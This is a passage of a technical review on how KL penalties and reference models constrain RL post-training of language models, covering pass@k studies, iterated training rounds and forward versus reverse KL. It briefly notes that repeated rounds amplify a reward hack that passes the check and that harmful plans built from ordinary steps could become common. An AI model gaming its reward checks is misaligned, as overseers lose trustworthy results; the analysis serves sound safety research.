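Removing the penalty did the least damage in an RLHF experiment by Sun and colleagues. They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original network and trains small added matrices, here with about 0.2% as many parameters. In comparisons against an older OpenAI model, judged by language models simulating human judges, the trained model won 48.2% without the penalty, 46.7% with the standard penalty, and 47.5% with a variant that counts negative estimates of the divergence as zero. Factual precision in short biographies was 38.4% without the penalty and 39.4% with it.

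Sun and colleagues suspect that freezing most of the network, as LoRA does, is itself a form of regularization. They lacked the hardware to test this by training the full network without the penalty. LoRA alone did not keep the outputs close to the reference model, however. Without the penalty, the divergence grew to about six times what it was with the penalty. Win rates peaked at a divergence of about 0.05 to 0.12 nats per token, or 10 to 24 nats over a 200-token reply. A policy can therefore stay useful on average at divergences large enough to make very rare outputs common.

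Even where a penalty remains, it may differ from the one in the theory. The formula for the best policy assumes a penalty on the whole output, which penalizes each token for its own divergence and that of every later token. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, point out that GRPO instead penalizes each token only for its own divergence. They recommend this for long reasoning, where rewards are reliable. But an opening then gets no extra penalty for leading into a stretch where the policy departs further from the reference model.

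### References that have already moved

The discussion so far has treated the reference model as the pretrained model. In practice, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, it is often a model that developers have already fine-tuned. The penalized runs of Li and colleagues are an exception, since they started from base models. Hong and colleagues started from a model already trained to follow instructions. Jin and colleagues started from a model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 reasoning samples to imitate its R1 model. A penalty toward such a model would keep the policy close to behavior that another model learned through reinforcement learning.

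Fine-tuning can remove much of the protection before the penalty applies, because the penalty does not count changes that fine-tuning has already made. Raising a one-in-a-million event to 50% takes 6.2 nats of KL divergence, but only 1.6 if fine-tuning has already raised it to 1%.

Some methods move the reference during training on purpose. Zhang and Ba replace it with a running average of the policy's own parameters:

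θ_avg ← η·θ_avg + (1 − η)·θ,

where θ stands for the current parameters and η is slightly below one. Together with a more accurate estimate of the KL divergence, this raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on OlympiadBench, a mathematics test, from 50.8% to 53.9%. On one test of questions that require a search engine, a 3-billion-parameter model improved from 29.7% to 45.8%.

The analysis also explains why a penalty toward an averaged reference limits how fast the policy moves but not how far. Suppose the reward pushes the parameters steadily in one direction, and let k be the strength with which the penalty pulls them back at each update. With a fixed reference, the policy stops once the pull equals the push. An averaged reference trails the policy at a constant distance, so the policy keeps moving at (1 − η)/(1 − η + k) of its unpenalized speed. With η = 0.99 and k = 0.01, the policy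 moves at half speed, and after 1,000 updates it would be about five times as far from its start as a fixed reference would allow. This is the extreme case, because a real reward stops pushing once the policy earns it reliably.

The same thing happens in steps if developers train a model under a penalty and then use the result as the reference for the next round. Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, prove that m such rounds, each trained to its optimum with coefficient β, are equivalent to a single round with coefficient β/m. Each round multiplies an output's probability by exp(r/β), where r is the output's reward, and rescales, so m rounds multiply it by exp(m·r/β).

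With a pass-or-fail reward and a mild penalty (β = 1), each round multiplies the odds of success by 2.7. If the pretrained model succeeds once in a million tries, the success rate is 2.2% after ten rounds and 99.8% after twenty. The KL divergence between consecutive policies never exceeds 0.13 nat, but the final policy is 13.8 nats from the pretrained model. The same arithmetic applies to a reward hack that passes the check.

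Song and Zhu tested the prediction on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model in two small tasks, choosing the next safety test to run and choosing the next step of a physics problem. They trained for eight rounds with β = 0.375 and updated the reference after each round. In theory, the result should have matched a single round with β = 0.047. It instead matched a single round with β of about 0.14 in one task and 0.16 in the other. Training therefore moved the policy less than the theory predicts, but still well beyond what one round at 0.375 would allow. Song and Zhu attribute the shortfall to the limited number of training steps. With β of 1.5 or more, the results came close to the theory.

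These were rounds within one project, with only a few possible choices at each step. Whether a laboratory's successive models form a similar chain depends on how often it starts again from a newly pretrained model, and closed laboratories rarely disclose this. Training logs record divergence from the current reference model, so the logged value can stay small in each generation while the total divergence from the original pretrained model grows. A developer who kept the original model could measure the total by scoring the newest policy's outputs under it.

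## Whether trained models solve what the reference model could not

Researchers who study reasoning usually test whether the pretrained model, given enough attempts, solves the same problems as the trained one. This is cruder than scoring the trained model's outputs under the pretrained model, but it needs only samples. The result matters because many training recipes now omit the KL penalty. If trained models rarely solve problems their pretrained model could not, reinforcement learning keeps outputs within the pretrained model's range even without the penalty, so omitting it matters less.

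### What repeated sampling can measure

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Researchers draw n answers to a problem, with n at least k, and count the correct ones, c. Their estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@1,024 also counts problems that a model can solve but seldom does.

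With unlimited attempts, a language model would solve every problem, because it gives every string of tokens some probability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) concede in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution. A failure at k = 1,024 therefore shows only that the success rate is probably well below one in a thousand, which is a modest KL distance. If the reference model solves a problem once in 22,000 tries, 1,024 tries will miss it about 95% of the time, yet a policy with a KL budget of 10 nats could solve it every time.

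Lucky guesses cause the opposite error, making a model seem able to solve problems it cannot. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to hard problems, which they defined as those a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the pretrained model gave at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 such problems. On AIME 2024, after the researchers removed easily guessed problems, it gave a sound solution to five of the six hard problems they could judge. Guessing matters much less in programming, where a solution must pass a set of tests.

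### Evidence that solutions stay in range

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, counting a problem as solved if any of k attempts was correct. The trained models solved more problems when k was small, but the base models matched and usually surpassed them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128.

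The researchers also trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model themselves, using GRPO without a KL penalty on 2,000 competition problems. The table gives its scores as training progressed.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
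| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Accuracy on the training problems more than quadrupled, while the share of problems the model could solve within 256 tries (pass@256) fell slightly. With five other training algorithms, pass@256 on new problems ended between 67.0% and 69.7%, so the early drop is no larger than the differences among algorithms. The decline is clearer in the longer training run.

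The starting models had solved nearly all the problems that the trained models solved. A trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, and its base model had solved those 19 and four others. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model had solved 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved.

Yue and colleagues then tested whether the base model assigns high probability to the trained model's solutions. They used perplexity, the exponential of a model's average surprise per token, which is low when the model assigns the text high probability. The trained model's answers had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers. This evidence is thin because it covers only two problems, with 16 answers from each model. Perplexity can also be low even if one decisive step was very unlikely, because it averages over tokens. If a 1,000-token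 solution contains a single token that the base model would pick once in a million times, that token raises the perplexity by only 1.4%.

These runs had no KL penalty, so it did not cause this narrowing. Adding one with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. Yue and colleagues attribute the limit to the policy's exploration. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the policy samples, and samples unlike the pretrained model's usual outputs are mostly invalid and get no reward. In contrast, a model trained to imitate solutions from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k, which shows that the network could learn better reasoning than reinforcement learning had produced.

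Problems that require a change of method give further support. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on problems that a familiar method solves, then tested them on similar-looking problems where that method fails or becomes very cumbersome. One training problem asks how many five-letter words can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's, which a solver can answer by listing cases. The test version allows n−1 copies of each of three letters and asks for words of length n. It is much easier to solve by counting all 3ⁿ words and subtracting the three that use only one letter.

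After training, accuracy on the test versions stayed low and was often 0%. In one setting it rose by 10 points, but the model was still using the old method, which happened to work on some variants. In another, finding the rank of a matrix, accuracy rose by 56 points on the familiar problems but fell from 70% to 40% on the ones that needed a new approach. Each run had only 1,000 training problems, so the results are weak evidence about much longer training.

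### Finishing, reliability and reach

A higher pass@1 can mean only that a model now answers before it runs out of tokens. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compares 20 released models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with the models they started from, on physics and mathematics problems. All the starting models reasoned at length before answering. The paper divides each change in accuracy into three parts. Finishing is the gain from answering within the token limit, and reliability is the gain from being right more often once finished. Reach is the gain on problems where the starting model finished all eight of its attempts and got every one wrong, minus the reverse.

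With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. Much of that gain was available without training. On problems where the trained models had gained at the 4,000-token limit, they scored 68% and the starting models 44%, but the starting models scored 80% when allowed 64,000 tokens. Where the starting models had enough tokens, most of the gain came from reliability. Reach never added more than 2.1 percentage points on any of four problem sets.

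Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. The starting model got 56 more attempts at each of 121 of these problems and solved 87. On another 22, the difference between the models disappeared when both answered again, and on nine, their answers differed only in form, which left three real differences. A reading of the other 23 problems found two more, for a total of five out of 144.

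The starting model could already produce most of the steps within solutions, too. Yang drew problems that the starting model sometimes solved and the trained model solved more often, and language-model readers identified 26 decisive steps. All 26 also appeared in the starting model's samples. In 17 cases, its wrong answers contained the right step but failed to carry it through.

These results are the strongest support for the idea that reinforcement learning mainly makes existing abilities more reliable. But they do not show that outputs stay near those of a pretrained model, because several of the starting models were not purely pretrained. They had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning.

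### Problems the pretrained model never solved

With ordinary language models, nobody knows exactly what the pretraining text contained. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by inventing a small world of symbols and pretraining a model from scratch only on that.

The grammar has 20 letters, each of which can expand into one or more longer strings, and each string can contract back into its letter. For example, if b can expand into "dff", then "dff" can contract to b. The pretraining text consisted of random chains of single expansions and contractions. The researchers then gave the model long words and rewarded it for contracting each one to a target letter within 256 tokens. At difficulty 1, a solution that writes out every single contraction just fits within this limit. Each further level adds one contraction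 beyond what the limit allows.

The table shows how often the pretrained model solved a problem at least once in 1,024 tries, with 16 problems at each level.

| Difficulty | Solved by the pretrained model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% |
| 2 | 18.75% |
| 3 | 6.25% |
| 4 | 0% |
| 5 | 0% |
| All levels | 17.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at the two hardest levels within 16 tries. The researchers could check every line it wrote because the rules are known. Early in training, successful solutions used mostly single contractions. After about 5,000 updates, the model increasingly merged steps. For example, given that "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a", it learned to go from "bae" to "a" in one line. It also learned to make independent contractions at the same time. By about update 12,500, merged contractions had become more common than single ones. By the end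 of training, most merged steps reused rules that the model had found earlier.

The reward did not require valid steps. It checked only the format and the final letter, so an invalid shortcut that ended correctly earned full marks. The model nevertheless came to favor valid shortcuts, and Abdulsalam and colleagues explain why with a short calculation. Suppose n of the G answers that GRPO compares on one problem succeed, and a certain kind of step appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Training then makes the step more common only if

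k⁺/n > k⁻/(G−n).

Invalid shortcuts appeared in many failures, so training suppressed them. A comparison method that learned only from successful answers copied the shortcuts too, and it stopped improving much earlier. This suppression depends on the check detecting failures. If an invalid step usually passed the check, then by the same inequality, training would reinforce it.

The new procedures emerged under a weak KL penalty toward the pretrained model, with a coefficient of 0.001. The solutions could still be within a realistic KL budget despite the zeros in the table. If the pretrained model's success rate on the 32 hardest problems were one in 100,000, it would most likely have failed in all 32,768 attempts, yet raising that rate to one half would take only about 5 nats.

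The same team tested Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on simplifying logic circuits. They replaced the names of the logic gates with meaningless tokens, so that the model could not apply what it already knew about them, and then taught it by example to eliminate one gate at a time. With 128 tokens per answer, this model solved 39 of the 40 circuits that fit within the limit, but it rarely solved the longer ones even in 1,024 tries. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at the four harder levels, with 16 tries each. Each of these solutions included at least one valid merged step.

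The model applied some of the merged steps to new cases. It had never needed to simplify X OR (Y XOR Y) to X during training, but did so correctly on 7 of the 9 test circuits where the rule applied. It did not use a structurally different rule, simplifying (X AND Y) OR X to X, on any of 11 circuits.

The original model failed both tasks because it did not have room to write out the long solution. In Yang's accounting, much of the gain would probably count as finishing. The shortcuts were also ordinary to a human reader, since anyone who does algebra learns to combine two lines into one. In this case, the trained model went beyond what its reference model could do in practice, and its outputs remained easy to follow.

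*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested a model on a less familiar task. Its DELTA testbed includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots by the colored tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for the puzzles, so the pretraining text could not have contained solutions written in it. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept exactly those tapes that contain a given color sequence. Qwen3-4B made 128 attempts at each test puzzle and solved none.

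Rewarding only complete solutions taught the model nothing, because no attempt earned a reward. The researchers therefore began with partial credit for the share of test cases a program passed, which raised the rate of complete solutions to a small fraction of 1%. They then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly, and the final model solved every test puzzle within 128 tries.

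Partial credit worked by shifting the policy until it began to produce complete solutions. Reinforcement learning samples from the current policy, not from the pretrained model, so the outputs it can find change as the policy changes. But on a harder family of puzzles, the policy never produced a complete solution even with partial credit.

DELTA also tested how the new skills carried over, using programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training on one complication at a time, such as a moving box or gravity, the model solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two of them, compared with almost none before. It still solved almost none of the problems that needed a qualitatively different solution, in line with *OMEGA*.

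Sun, Cao and colleagues cite ProRL, a recipe for prolonged training, as earlier evidence that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities. ProRL's gains were on two-dimensional letter puzzles that the base model handled poorly. Yang tested a successor, ProRL v2, on physics and mathematics and found that it reliably solved only three problems that its starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts. ProRL v2 accounted for two of the five physics cases that held up, so longer training may extend a model's abilities somewhat.

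### New wholes from familiar parts

Both sets of results make sense if reinforcement learning can combine skills that a model already has, but only when the model can already produce the combination occasionally. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested this with models of 100 million parameters that they pretrained on synthetic arithmetic word problems of 2 to 10 operations. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

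On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, the same pattern Yue and colleagues had found. On problems of 11 to 20 operations, it could also raise pass@128, by up to 42 percentage points. The gains were reliable when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the model had seen. Those problems were hard, but the model still solved some of them in 128 tries.

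A second experiment varied how much of the pretraining text came from a new setting, such as problems about a school instead of a zoo. The pretraining problems in the new setting needed only two operations, while those in the old setting needed up to 20. When the new setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to carry the longer reasoning over to it. At 1%, it succeeded, even on 20-operation problems. Because such a small share can be enough, it is hard to rule out an ability on the grounds that the relevant material is rare in pretraining text.

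A model that has learned individual operations cannot always combine them. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, taught small models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit, wrapping around after nine. The test problems chained two to four operations and always included both kinds. The table gives accuracy on these problems before and after reinforcement learning.

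| Examples seen before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B, before | Qwen3-1.7B, after | Gemma-3-1B, before | Gemma-3-1B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operation only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both operations, never mixed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 47.6% |
| Both, plus 100 mixed chains | 6.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 97.9% |
| Both, plus 300 mixed chains | 75.1% | 98.8% | 96.0% | 98.9% |

In the second row, both models performed each operation almost perfectly and solved none of the 150 test chains in 64 tries, but only Gemma improved. According to its logs, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries each before training, and those rare successes gave reinforcement learning something to reinforce. Six successes in 128,000 attempts is about one in 21,000. If every chain had that success rate, raising it to 47.6% would take about 4 nats of KL.

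Qu predicts what reinforcement learning will do by measuring whether the model ever produces a complete solution within a realistic number of tries and whether it can perform each part separately. If it can do both, training mostly amplifies abilities it already has. If it can perform the parts but almost never combines them, training may create a new ability, provided that a success occurs. If it can't perform the parts, training usually fails.

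The evidence for the measure of complete solutions is stronger. Some models were trained on only one operation separately, plus 300 mixed chains. They failed nearly every test of the other operation alone, but they used it correctly inside chains and improved with reinforcement learning. Qu therefore does not claim that testing the parts adds predictive power.

For safety purposes, a developer cannot assume that a trained model will do only what the reference model is known to do, because a harmful plan made of ordinary steps could become common in the same way as Gemma's chains. The plan would still have to occur once and earn a reward, but large training runs draw many samples. An output with a one-in-a-million chance would occur about ten times in ten million attempts.

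### The direction of the KL penalty

The usual penalty, KL(π‖π₀), is the reverse KL divergence. The forward divergence, KL(π₀‖π), averages over the reference model's outputs instead of the policy's. In *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration*, Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that the reverse penalty is the main reason trained models fail to surpass their base models at large k, because it rules out outputs the reference model never produces. They prove that with a forward penalty and a bonus for varied outputs, the probability of these outputs rises exponentially with their reward.

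Since language models give every output some probability, the practical question is what happens to very rare ones. Without the bonus for variety, the best policy under a forward penalty with coefficient β is

π(y) = β·π₀(y) / (λ − r(y)),

where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. With a pass-or-fail reward and β = 0.1, suppose the reference model succeeds once in a million tries. The reverse penalty allows a success rate of 2.2%. The forward penalty allows 90%, and it would still allow 90% if the reference model succeeded once in a trillion tries.

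As in the driving experiments, the forward penalty barely discourages a policy from adding new behavior. It does discourage dropping the reference model's usual behavior, but a policy that keeps that behavior 10% of the time has a forward divergence of only about 2.3 nats, whatever it does the other 90% of the time. A developer who wants familiar outputs should therefore not rely on the forward penalty, while one who wants unusual solutions has a reason to choose it.

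RAPO, from Deng and colleagues, replaces the reverse KL penalty with a forward one and flattens the reference distribution where rewards are low. The code's per-token penalty is r·log r − r + 1, where r is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. For a token that the reference model almost never picks, this penalty approaches 1 and goes no higher. The reverse penalty is 13.8 nats for a policy that always picks a token to which the reference model assigns a one-in-a-million probability.

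The RAPO experiments trained Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 mathematics problems and tested them with 1,024 tries per problem. On a hard subset of AIME 2025 where the 7-billion-parameter base model scored zero, RAPO solved 47.9%, compared with 16.6% for GRPO with the reverse KL penalty. On the full set, RAPO scored 71.4%, GRPO 65.7% and the base model 64.6%. The 3-billion-parameter RAPO model did slightly worse than its base model on AIME 2024, with 63.0% against 64.6%. Lucky guesses may account for some of the successes, because the answers are whole numbers and the models had so many tries.

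Yue and colleagues found the same limit at large k without any penalty, so the direction of the penalty cannot be the whole explanation. RAPO resets its reference to the current policy after each round of training, which by itself loosens the constraint. Even with the reverse penalty, the trained models solved some problems in the hard subsets that their base models had failed.

### What a new theorem reveals

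AI systems proved long-open theorems in 2026. These proofs are new in that nobody had written them before, but KL divergence depends on how improbable an output was under the reference model, which cannot be determined from the finished proof. A laboratory might have drawn a million drafts from a model and kept the one that passed a proof checker. Even without training, selecting the best of a million drafts moves the output distribution at most 13.8 nats from the model's own.

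Scoring the published text under the pretrained model would not settle the question either, because one idea can be worded in countless ways, each with a tiny probability. Qu proposes a more useful test for solutions in general, the handoff curve. Researchers give the pretrained model the first few steps of a correct solution, measure how often it completes the rest, and repeat this with more steps. If the model usually completed a proof once it had the key lemma, the lemma would be the improbable part. If it failed even when given most of the proof, the trained model would have moved much further from its reference.
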